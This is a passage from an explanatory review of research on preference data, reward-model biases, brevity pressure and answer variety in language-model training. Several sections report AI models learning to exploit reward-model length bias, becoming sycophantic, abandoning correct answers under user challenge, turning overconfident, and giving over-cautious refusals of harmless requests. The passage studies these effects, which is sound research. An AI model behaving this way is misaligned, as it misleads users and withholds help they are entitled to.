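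The experiment made the bias unusually easy to learn. No other pair in the training data contained a list, so nothing contradicted the biased labels, and only format could explain them. In ordinary data, where lists appear in both good and bad answers, the same 100 pairs would probably have much less effect. But ordinary data contains far more than 100 pairs that favor formatting. In a sample of LMArena votes, 38.8 percent of preferred answers and 31.7 percent of rejected ones contained a list. In a collection that GPT-4 judged, 42.8 percent of preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 16.8 percent of rejected ones.

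Language models trained with these reward models also came to use more bold text and lists. Zhang and colleagues first used DPO to train a version of Llama 3, with the reward models choosing among its answers. This version already used a lot of bold text and many lists, and training increased its use of both, even with the reward model whose data had contained neither.

A second experiment compared DPO on a fixed set of answers with RLHF and multi-round DPO, which keep generating new answers. The latter two produced more formatting. After one round on 20,000 prompts, a model was about as biased as one trained on 60,000 prompts all at once, and further rounds added to the bias. This build-up is expected when each batch of answers comes from a model that has already shifted. A model that formats every answer the same way also loses variety, though the experiment didn't measure that.

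### Finding preferences nobody thought to test

All of these studies began with a list of suspected features, such as length or bold text. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that finds features without such a list.

The method starts by converting each answer in a pair into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and subtracting one list from the other. The result represents how the answers differ, but not in a form that people can read. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 recurring features, using only about four for each pair. This restriction makes each feature more likely to have one recognizable meaning, such as "uses emojis". A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of it and negative when answer B does.

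Next, a language model is given five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. To check the description, another model picks which answer fits the description better in each of 300 pairs it hasn't seen. The researchers keep the description only if these choices correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset passed.

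The last step is a regression that predicts which answer the rater chose:

Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γd).

In this formula, z is the feature's value, d is the difference in word count between the answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature is associated with being chosen when the answers are the same length. To make β easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into a change in win rate, which is the chance that A wins when A has more of the feature minus the chance that A wins when B has more.

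If refusing changes the win rate by −31 points, a refusal wins about 34.5 percent of the time against an answer of the same length that complies. The order of the answers is random, so their chances of winning add up to 100 percent. Since those chances differ by 31 points, they must be 34.5 and 65.5 percent. Subtracting 31 points from an even chance, which gives 19 percent, is an easy misreading of the definition.

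### Refusals, hedges and headings

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some results for four of them. HH-RLHF is a set of about 160,000 pairs that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. PRISM is an international study in which people talked to 21 models, often about values or controversial topics. The Reddit data consists of comments ranked by users' votes.

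| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text (Markdown) | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking for clarification | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
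| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The datasets conflict most sharply on refusals. In HH-RLHF, an answer that refuses a violent or illegal request beats one that engages with it about 57 percent of the time. In LMArena, refusals win about 34.5 percent of the time. The researchers confirmed that the strongest cases in LMArena were mostly correct refusals of toxic requests, paired with answers that often contained unsafe content.

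Hedging has no consistent effect either. Definite answers gain votes on Reddit. PRISM's participants preferred neutrality to strong opinions but disliked answers that took no position. In Community Alignment, another dataset, saying that the answer depends on the person's circumstances changed the win rate by only 1 point.

The 14-point loss in HH-RLHF is weaker evidence against hedging than it looks, because the feature combines expressing uncertainty with deflecting the question. It covers both "it will probably rain" and "I'm not sure what you mean". Raters may have been penalizing responses that didn't answer the question.

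The researchers point out that these effects are correlations, so raters may prefer answers with a certain feature because of something else that accompanies it. In Community Alignment, for example, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability lost 34 points. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically left or center, and the examples suggest that they simply found the subject irrelevant to their questions. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability even in answers to people who ask about it.

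The 32 features also leave out a good deal of what a reward model can learn from these datasets. Together they achieved about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Where the researchers could check the features against raters' own explanations, 60 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active in that pair of answers, compared with 33 percent for four randomly chosen inactive features.

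### What "helpful" selects for

A developer who selects answers for helpfulness will therefore get more refusals from one dataset and fewer from another. One reason is that the raters judged answers by different criteria. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* that HH-RLHF merges two collections with separate instructions. For about 73 percent of the data, people asked a model for help and chose the more helpful answer. For the rest, they tried to provoke harmful answers and identified the more harmful one, based only on harm. Visitors to LMArena get no instruction about harm, so they can reward a model for doing what they asked.

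Raters also choose only between the answers they are shown. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the answers that raters had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8 percent were acceptable, meaning that the model declined or explained the problem. Another 43.7 percent were harmful, but the alternative was worse. The other 44.5 percent were harmless only because the model had failed to answer, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. Training on such pairs could teach a model that failing to answer is safe. Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three small models on HH-RLHF and found that the models' tendency to refuse harmless requests differed between demographic groups. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the part of the data about harm, which may contribute to this difference.

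The range of answers shown to raters also affects what the labels measure. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed raters to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 different models, some of which avoided controversial topics, so its labels contain a lot of information about whether people want a model to engage. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers reflecting diverse values. Those answers mostly engaged with the question and differed in their content, so the labels contain little information about refusals.

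Even raters of the same data disagree. In Community Alignment, raters usually chose answers with bullet points over answers in paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18 percent of raters prefer paragraphs. A single reward model trained on everyone's labels would tend to give bullet points to the people who prefer paragraphs.

Developers often pool several preference datasets, which makes conflicts between them harder to see. Opposing labels might cancel out, or the reward model might learn that refusals are good in conversations like those in HH-RLHF and bad in ones like those in LMArena. Either result would be hard to predict from the word "helpful".

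### Relabeling the worst examples

The sparse autoencoder gives each pair a value for each feature, so a developer can find the pairs behind an unwanted preference and change their labels. Movva and colleagues took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the corrected data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a harder version of RewardBench.

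With the original labels, the reward model scored the right answer highest on 8.9 percent of the safety questions, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. After 1,000 swaps, it did so on 46.2 percent. Accuracy on the other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

A score of 46.2 percent is still poor, and the experiment tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot trained with the corrected scores would refuse. But changing only a small group of identifiable votes had a large effect, which is fairly strong evidence that those votes caused much of the problem.

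The same votes also affect how models rank. Recalculating LMArena's ratings with the swapped labels moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer who chose between models by their original ratings would have been selecting partly for compliance with harmful requests.

### Can refusals be equally common among winners and losers?

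In April 2026, Oprea and Bâra reported in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that 72 to 73 percent of both the chosen and the rejected answers in HH-RLHF were refusals. They concluded that refusing is not a strong factor in people's choices, which seems to contradict the finding that HH-RLHF's raters cared about refusals.

The figure is very hard to believe. Most of HH-RLHF consists of ordinary requests for help with topics such as cooking, history and holidays, and a model that refused nearly three-quarters of the time would have been useless. Oprea and Bâra mention a "refusal indicator" but don't say how it recognizes a refusal. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo label the same dataset and found refusals in 4.8 percent of the chosen entries and 4.8 percent of the rejected ones.

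The April analysis probably counted many answers that weren't refusals, but both studies found equal refusal rates for chosen and rejected answers. The way the dataset stores its examples may explain this. Each entry contains a whole conversation, and the chosen and rejected versions are identical until the final answer. Oprea and Bâra's sample entries show these full conversations, and their "responses" average about 950 characters, so they seem to have measured the conversations as well as the final answers. Revel and colleagues also labeled entries that are mostly shared text. A refusal early in a conversation would count in both versions.

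Even if the rates really are equal, raters may not be ignoring refusals. Suppose 200 pairs each contain one refusal, and half of the pairs concern harmful requests. If raters choose the refusal in 57 of the 100 pairs about harmful requests and 43 of the 100 about harmless ones, the chosen and rejected answers will each include 100 refusals. The overall covariance between refusal and selection is zero, but a reward model can still learn to favor refusals of harmful requests and penalize refusals of harmless ones.

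Revel and colleagues found some evidence that reward models learn something about refusals from HH-RLHF. They compared a reward model trained partly on this data with an earlier version not trained on it, and estimated how much each feature of an answer added to the score when the other features stayed the same. The later version placed more weight on the ability to refuse.

The April analysis is more useful for comparing length, because subtracting one version of a conversation from the other removes the text they share. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answers were on average only about 3 words longer than the rejected ones, compared with 32 words in the LMArena sample that Zhang and colleagues measured.

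### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Perhaps developers could avoid these side effects by asking people what they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from PRISM to test how well people's stated priorities match their ratings of answers. PRISM's participants first rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity. Helpfulness and factual accuracy scored highest, averaging about 90 out of 100. The participants then had several conversations, each starting with up to four models answering the same prompt, and scored every answer from 1 to 100.

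The analysis covered 29,347 answers from 1,396 people. It compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote each one and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how the score changed when a feature increased by one standard deviation.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating (points) | Did the survey ask about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | No |
| Similarity to the prompt, as a measure of relevance | +3.69 | Yes |
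| Phrases typical of refusals or AI disclaimers | −2.14 | No |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | No |
| Cautionary phrases, as a measure of safety | +0.05 | Yes |

Length had the largest effect, although nobody had asked about it. Its effect may be smaller than the table suggests, because length added only 1.84 points later in the conversations, when participants compared two answers from the same model. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference, which is further evidence that people don't always mark down hedged answers.

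People who said that a quality mattered to them didn't give noticeably more weight to the text feature meant to represent it. This doesn't prove that they misunderstood their own wishes, because most of those text features were poor measures. How closely an answer resembled the prompt, for example, hardly predicted whether people found it helpful. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people's stated priorities did match their ratings: those who cared more than others about creativity gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered creative.

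Concrete requests were a better guide to how much people valued length. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations favored longer answers less. A developer who wants to know how much length matters to a user should probably ask about length, since asking about helpfulness won't reveal it.

### When are longer or less hedged answers better?

A shift toward longer answers isn't an error if the extra words contain something people wanted, as they often did in PRISM. The median answer had only 57 words, and 24 percent of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, compared with 7 percent who asked for a shorter one. The method for detecting these requests missed most of them, so the true shares are probably higher. Length also mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, since there is usually more to say in those cases.

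Raters who prefer 100 words to 50 won't necessarily prefer 600 to 300. The answers that GPT-4 preferred in the collection Zhang and colleagues examined already averaged 325 words. RLHF can push a model well beyond the lengths its raters compared, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

Longer answers can also look better than they are. PRISM's participants perceived longer answers as more factual, but nobody checked whether they were. To find out whether people prefer length itself, a researcher can compare answers that contain the same information in different numbers of words, but this is difficult in practice. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to lengthen answers without adding substance, but their published example turns a short sentence about exercise into one that also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol. A person who prefers the longer version may prefer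 it for those details.

Training can sometimes improve answers while making them shorter. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, then trained a new reward model on it. RLHF with that model gave answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 before RLHF, and the simulated raters preferred them to the answers from standard RLHF 57 percent of the time. On that dataset, much of the extra length was evidently unnecessary. The same correction didn't work on the other two datasets. The WebGPT reward model became little better than guessing, and RLHF on RLCD gave somewhat shorter answers that won less often.

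Removing a hedge is an improvement only if the doubt is unjustified. If someone asks how long to boil an egg and the model replies that it isn't sure what they mean, selecting against that reply makes the model better. But if the model says that a drug is "probably" safe and is wrong in three out of ten such cases, removing the "probably" makes the answer sound better and leaves the reader worse informed. A rater who doesn't know the facts can't tell whether the doubt is justified, and may reward confidence in both cases.

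None of the preference datasets in this section can show how often each situation occurs, because that would require knowing which answers were correct. Movva and colleagues deliberately left out questions with objectively correct answers. They warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty instead of learning to help where it can, and they cite earlier research in which training on that dataset made models overconfident. A developer could test for this by comparing how often a model's confident answers are right before and after training.

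Users and developers can disagree about refusals in ways that better measurement can't resolve. When a visitor to LMArena votes for the model that complied with a toxic request, the vote accurately records what that visitor wanted. A developer may still reverse it, as in the relabeling experiment, because the answer could harm other people who had no vote.

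## What is lost when short answers are selected?

A developer might select short answers to reverse the drift toward long ones. Suppose someone asks when the last train leaves, and the two candidate answers are "The last train leaves at 11:40" and "The last train leaves at 11:40, though I'm not sure it runs on Sundays." A rater choosing the more helpful answer could pick either, depending on whether the warning seemed useful. Selecting the shorter answer always removes the warning, because adding a hedge to an answer makes it longer.

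The rule can also select for expressions of doubt. "I'm not sure" has only three words, so the rule would choose it over both answers. Selecting for brevity could therefore remove careful qualifications while keeping curt non-answers.

The overall effect of selecting short answers depends on how length and doubt are related in real answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models sometimes wrote more when they were unsure, because they hedged, qualified and elaborated. If that is common, filtering a whole dataset for brevity would also remove many of the questions the model found hard.

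### A penalty for length in RLHF

The clearest experiment on what brevity costs comes from the same paper, which is mostly a set of proofs about how correcting one bias in a reward can worsen another. Lamparth and colleagues used RLHF to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with an off-the-shelf reward model from the Skywork family. They subtracted a penalty for length from each score:

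reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

Four models were trained with λ set to 0, four with 4 and four with 8, using a different random seed for each model within a setting. With λ = 8, a 100-token answer loses 8 points and a 200-token answer loses 16.

The models then had to write answers to 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, and state the probability that each answer was right. Another 1,000 questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

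| | Before RLHF | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length of ordinary answers (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The last row gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

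The runs with λ = 0 are the control. RLHF without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes at higher λ. At λ = 4, these changes could be noise. At λ = 8, they are too large for that, but the size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 0.29 to 0.52. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked without side effects.

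Lamparth and colleagues correctly describe the result as overconfidence, but most of it comes from a fall in accuracy. The gap between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43. Accuracy fell by 0.15, while stated confidence rose by only 0.04.

Their explanation is that reward models tend to give higher scores to confident wording, and a length penalty removes the hedges that would soften it. This is plausible, but they didn't count hedges in the answers. The explanation also doesn't cover why the models gave more wrong answers to quiz questions.

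Lamparth and colleagues also didn't measure refusals. If the penalized models declined more questions, those refusals would presumably have counted as wrong answers. They think an increase in refusals is unlikely, and the rise in stated confidence gives that view some support. But they also cite a 2025 experiment in which models trained with a similar penalty began to give over-cautious refusals. That experiment provided examples but didn't compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalized model.

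The experiment applied a penalty to the reward rather than filtering data, which would also have changed the mix of questions. It used only one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts. It is good evidence that pressure for brevity can damage accuracy, but it can't show how much damage a filter would do.

### Shorter answers that take the user's side

Hedges aren't the only thing that takes up space. Telling people that they are wrong usually requires some explanation, while agreeing with them doesn't.

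Lamparth and colleagues looked for this pattern in 14,375 answers that eight language models had given to posts on a Reddit forum. Each poster had described a dispute and asked whether they were at fault, and other Reddit users had judged them to be at fault. A model judge labeled whether each answer endorsed what the poster had done. After adjustment for the model and the post, endorsing answers were 124.5 characters, or roughly 20 English words, shorter than the others (95 percent interval 109 to 140 characters).

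In separate queries, the models had also given a yes-or-no verdict on each post. Where that verdict cleared the poster, the written answer was only 15 characters shorter, with an interval from 30 characters shorter to a fraction of a character longer. This doesn't contradict the main result, because the verdict matched the judge's label for the written answer only 72 percent of the time.

A filter that kept the shorter of two answers to the same post would therefore probably favor agreement with the poster. But the data are observational, and longer answers may be the more agreeable ones elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which training a model to exploit a reward model's bias toward long answers also made the trained model more sycophantic. Their own length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy. When a user challenged a correct answer, the models switched to a wrong one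 58 percent of the time with λ = 0, 65 percent with λ = 4 and 60 percent with λ = 8.

### Asking for concise answers

Instructions can also show which qualities go together, because the same model can answer the same message with and without a request to be brief. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 style words that researchers often put in chatbot instructions, such as "friendly", "expert" and "concise", on three language models. One of the three, Qwen3-8B, compared each styled reply with a neutral one.

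Replies written under the instruction to be concise seemed more expert than the neutral reply only 25.6 percent of the time, and more helpful 23.2 percent of the time. A result of 50 percent would mean that the instruction made no difference. The concise replies also seemed slightly less impartial, at 44.9 percent.

Cho and colleagues then tried to restore the lost expertise in Llama 3. They either asked the model for both expertise and concision, or asked only for concision while steering its internal activity toward expertise.

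| Method | Judged more concise than neutral | Judged more expert than neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for "concise" | 81% | 28% |
| Ask for "expert" | 48% | 71% |
| Ask for "concise and expert" | 48% | 71% |
| Ask for "concise", steer toward expertise | 37% | 66% |

Asking for both concision and expertise had the same effect as asking only for expertise. Steering was worse, leaving the replies less concise than neutral ones.

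These results are one fairly small model's ratings of how expert the replies seemed, and nobody checked whether the concise replies were less accurate. The judge may just associate expertise with detail. That association would still matter to a developer who filters data with a model judge, because selecting for brevity and then for expertise could largely cancel each other out. The problem doesn't always occur. For example, asking another model for a "polite and efficient" reply made it seem both more polite and more efficient than asking for politeness alone.

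### Fine-tuning on the shortest answers

Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, on the shortest or the longest answers in three public datasets. GPT-4 compared each resulting model with one trained on the full dataset. The score is 1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons, so it ranges from 0, if the model trained on selected answers lost every comparison, to 2, if it won every one. A score of 1 means parity.

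| Dataset and amount kept | Shortest answers | Longest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 examples | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| WizardLM, 6 percent | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| Dolly, 1,000 examples | 0.21 | 1.14 |

The score of 0.21 means the model lost at least 79 percent of comparisons, and nearly 90 percent if there were no ties. Shen reads it as a loss rate of 79 percent.

GPT-4's preference for detailed answers explains part of this. Its instructions listed the level of detail as something to reward. Shen read 50 comparisons won by the model trained on Alpaca's longest answers. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well, but GPT-4 chose the more detailed one. Shen thought the extra detail made those answers more helpful, and found only four cases in which GPT-4 chose a worse answer because it was more detailed. Telling GPT-4 to ignore length changed few of its decisions.

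The benefit of long answers also appeared in tests that don't use a judge. On seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on Alpaca's longest answers averaged 49.9, compared with 47.9 for a model trained on a random selection and 46.2 for one trained on the full dataset. Shen didn't run these tests on the models trained on the shortest answers, so it's unclear whether selecting short answers lowered the models' knowledge or only made their responses shorter.

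Selecting answers by length also changed the mix of tasks. Of the instructions with the longest answers in Alpaca, 70 percent were requests to write, generate, create or compose something. The shortest answers presumably belonged to tasks such as naming a capital city or sorting items into categories. A model trained only on those would have seen few examples of tasks like writing a letter. The poor scores may therefore be due as much to the missing tasks as to the shortness of the answers. A developer could avoid losing those tasks by choosing the shortest of several answers to each instruction.

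### Cutting training answers short

A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that filtered fine-tuning data purely for brevity and then measured hedging or refusals in the trained model. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) came closest, but it shortened training answers instead of selecting short ones.

Han started with 519 answers that Qwen3.8-27B had written to Korean prompts. The median answer was 1,076 characters long. For one version of the data, Han cut each answer off at the end of a sentence, leaving a median of about 143 characters.

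| Share of answers containing | Full answers | Cut answers |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 51.5% | 23.5% |
| A clarifying question | 33.7% | 8.7% |
| A request for more information | 25.4% | 7.1% |
| A list | 58.0% | 15.2% |

Cutting answers short probably removes more qualifications than filtering for short answers does. The model tended to commit itself at the start of an answer and add qualifications later, so cutting removed them. An answer that was short to begin with could still contain one.

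Han then fine-tuned the model on each version and asked it 8,139 questions from KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias. Each question came with too little information to answer, so the right reply was "unknown". Before fine-tuning, the model gave another answer 18.6 percent of the time. Training on the full answers lowered that rate by an average of 1.5 percentage points over three runs, and training on the cut answers lowered it by 0.5 points. Training on a third version, in which a program had rewritten the answers in a short, plain style with few hedges, raised it by 0.8 points.

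So the model guessed more after training on shorter, less hedged text. The difference between the full and rewritten versions is statistically reliable but small, and the rewriting changed formality and formatting as well as length. Han also made a fourth version that was short but kept its hedges, which could have shown whether removing the hedges caused the increase. Its three runs changed the rate by −2.5, −0.6 and +1.7 points, which is too inconsistent to tell.

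Training on the cut answers also failed to make the model brief. Its answers were still about 1,300 characters long, the same as after training on the full answers. A developer who measured only the length of the training data would have expected much shorter ones. This may be because the cut answers were openings the same model had written, so the only new thing to learn was where to stop.

Training on the rewritten answers made the model brief, but it also left out important warnings more often. Han asked it about investments and used a program to look for statements that Korean industry rules call for, such as a warning that investors can lose their money. The program found them in 27.6 percent of applicable cases before training and 6.1 percent after. When Han told both versions of the model how long their answers should be, the gap shrank to about 5 percentage points or less, so most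 of the loss seems tied to short answers in general rather than to this particular training.

Short answers didn't have to omit the warnings. After further training on answers with warnings, the model included them in 94.5 percent of cases, and when told to write 800 characters, it still wrote less than the original model did. However, Han's records aren't enough to confirm which model produced which of the investment answers.

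### Shorter reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and for these models there is a good case for brevity. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that wrong answers tend to be considerably longer than right ones. If a model attempts a problem several times, its shortest attempt is usually more reliable than its longest. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) describes training a model to prefer shorter answers. Accuracy remained acceptable, and most of the reduction in length came from wrong answers.

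Models may often reason at length because a problem is hard, in which case making them write less won't make it easier. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that training on shorter answers can badly hurt performance. They had a 7-billion-parameter model solve mathematics problems, sometimes with the solution in view. They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers, written either with or without the solution in view, and tested it on four sets of problems. Scores fell on all four after training on the answers written with the solution in view. The table shows two of the sets, of which AIME24 is the harder.

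| Fine-tuning data | AIME24 score | MATH500 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Written without the solution (about 12,000 tokens each) | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| Written with the solution in view (about 2,000 tokens each) | 20.2 | 65.5 |

Every training answer was correct, so wrong answers can't explain the damage. Kim and colleagues point to the loss of expressions of doubt. On a set of 100 problems, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" 182.5 times per answer when it didn't have the solution and 8.8 times when it did. The rate fell from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens, so the use of these words fell proportionally more than answer length. A model that never writes them may have fewer chances to catch a mistake.

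The short answers in this test were short because the model already had the solution when it wrote them. Training on them taught it to imitate a confidence that it wouldn't have on a new problem. The test didn't use a brevity filter, and one that selected naturally short answers wouldn't have quite the same flaw.

Two more experiments support the role of doubt. Kim and colleagues penalized the doubtful words directly during reinforcement learning, which made answers shorter and less accurate, though the drop in accuracy was smaller. Earlier work by the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), fine-tuned models on correct reasoning they had written when instructed not to express doubt. Accuracy fell from 13.3 to 6.7 percent for one model and from 16.7 to 3.3 percent for another. All four figures are multiples of one-thirtieth,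 which suggests a test of only 30 problems, so the exact sizes of these drops don't mean much.

Losing expressions of doubt can be harmless when the task is narrow. Kim and colleagues discuss a chemistry dataset with only six main types of problem, where similar training made answers shorter and more accurate. In their own experiments with mathematics, training on 128 problems or fewer quickly raised scores on those problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. But the smaller the training set, the worse the model did on unfamiliar problems.

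Using the shortest answer as a target can also make training fail. *ShorterBetter* (2025) rewards a model for matching a target length, normally that of its shortest correct answer. If no answer is correct, the target is the average length. Using the length of the shortest answer instead in that case made training collapse within 100 steps, even though correct answers still earned a reward.

Math tests may miss other losses. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) tested the safety, resistance to made-up information and performance across languages of models whose reasoning had already been compressed. Compression often made models worse in these respects, and the standard reasoning tests didn't show the decline.

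## Does selection make text and answers less varied?

Selection often reduces variety, but "variety" can mean three things: the range of topics and sources in a dataset, how much a model's answers to different prompts differ from one another, and how many different answers a model gives to the same prompt over many tries. Selection can reduce one of these without affecting the others.

Suppose a fine-tuning dataset has 100 questions on 100 topics, each with ten different good answers, and a developer keeps only the top-rated answer to each question. The dataset still covers all 100 topics, and answers to different questions still differ, but a model trained on it may learn to give the same answer every time it gets the same question. Conversely, if a model picks at random from the same ten plots whenever someone asks for a story, its repeated answers to one prompt will vary, but its answers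 to different prompts will be too similar.

### Topics and formats on the web

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) examines how quality filters change the mix of web text. The researchers trained classifiers to give each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as "tutorial" or "product page". They then applied two filters separately to 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, keeping roughly the top 15 percent with each. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores pages for educational value, while the DCLM filter favors pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations.

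The effective number of topics summarizes how varied a mix is. It is calculated as exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of each topic, and equals 24 if all 24 topics are equally common and 1 if a single topic makes up the whole dataset. The first two rows of the table apply the formula to the shares that Wettig and colleagues published, and the other rows give some of those shares.

| | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
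|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics | 21 | 15 | 19 |
| Effective number of formats | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |

Both filters reduced variety, but by less than the changes in individual categories' shares might suggest. FineWeb-Edu quadrupled the share of knowledge articles, yet the effective number of formats barely fell because the filter also cut some very common formats. Large losses can go unnoticed when variety is measured with such broad categories. For example, the topic and format labels don't cover dialect, and FineWeb-Edu contains very little African American English.

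The change in topics and formats also explains much of the FineWeb-Edu filter's benefit. Wettig and colleagues trained a model on randomly chosen pages with the same mix of topics and formats as the filtered data. This produced 84 percent of the filter's improvement in average score on nine tests. For the DCLM filter, the same method produced only 35 percent of the improvement.

Matching FineWeb-Edu's topic and format proportions worsened the models' predictions of ordinary web text much less than applying the filter itself did. Perplexity was 12.1 without filtering, 12.9 with the matched proportions and 14.7 with the filter. Most of the increase therefore came from which pages the filter chose within each topic and format, which can't be detected by counting topics.

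Changing the mix of topics can improve a model's score without widening their range. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection scored 56.0 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, slightly below the 57.5 of a model trained on unfiltered data. The score rose to 62.5 when the researchers set the proportions of topics and formats to suit HellaSwag and one other test, then applied the filter within each category. The new mix had more pages on home and hobbies and many more tutorials, but its effective number of topics was still about 15.

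### Repeated answers after preference training

Robert Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF in 2023. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026, EACL student workshop) reports that the RLHF models did better on kinds of prompts that weren't in their training data but gave less varied answers. Janiak and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more training methods and added safety examples to the preference data.

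They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, with supervised learning, then trained copies of it with four methods: DPO; PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF; KTO, which needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer; and ORPO, which combines preference learning with imitation of the preferred answers.

Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The table shows how much those answers varied in meaning, measured by embedding distance, for a general set of prompts and a set of harder instructions. It also shows how often a model judge rated an answer factually worse than a reference answer.

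| Training | Variety, general prompts | Factually worse, general prompts | Variety, harder instructions | Factually worse, harder instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.288 | 39.5% | 0.211 | 24.2% |
| PPO | 0.302 | 41.1% | 0.209 | 24.6% |
| DPO | 0.261 | 33.8% | 0.188 | 15.0% |
| KTO | 0.195 | 33.1% | 0.202 | 14.2% |
| ORPO | 0.308 | 37.9% | 0.212 | 18.9% |

In tests by Janiak and colleagues, DPO and KTO reduced variety, but PPO gave more varied answers than supervised fine-tuning on two of the four sets of prompts. Their conclusion that every method except ORPO reduced variety is therefore too broad. PPO is the method closest to what Kirk and colleagues studied, so these results at best partly confirm the 2023 finding. PPO may have preserved more variety because Janiak and colleagues chose a penalty strong enough to keep the model close to the original, after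 weaker penalties made it refuse too many harmless requests.

The overall variety score hardly differed between methods, partly because it averages measures that can move in opposite directions. On prompts like those in the training data, KTO made answers less varied in meaning (from 0.258 to 0.216) but more varied in wording (from 0.680 to 0.701 on a corrected distinct score).

The training method also mattered less than temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the variety of the supervised model's answers on those prompts from 0.069 to 0.258.

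*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can vary either less or more than the data they are supposed to match, depending on the model and the dataset. Supervised fine-tuning could bring variety closer to the target in both cases.

### A taste for familiar text

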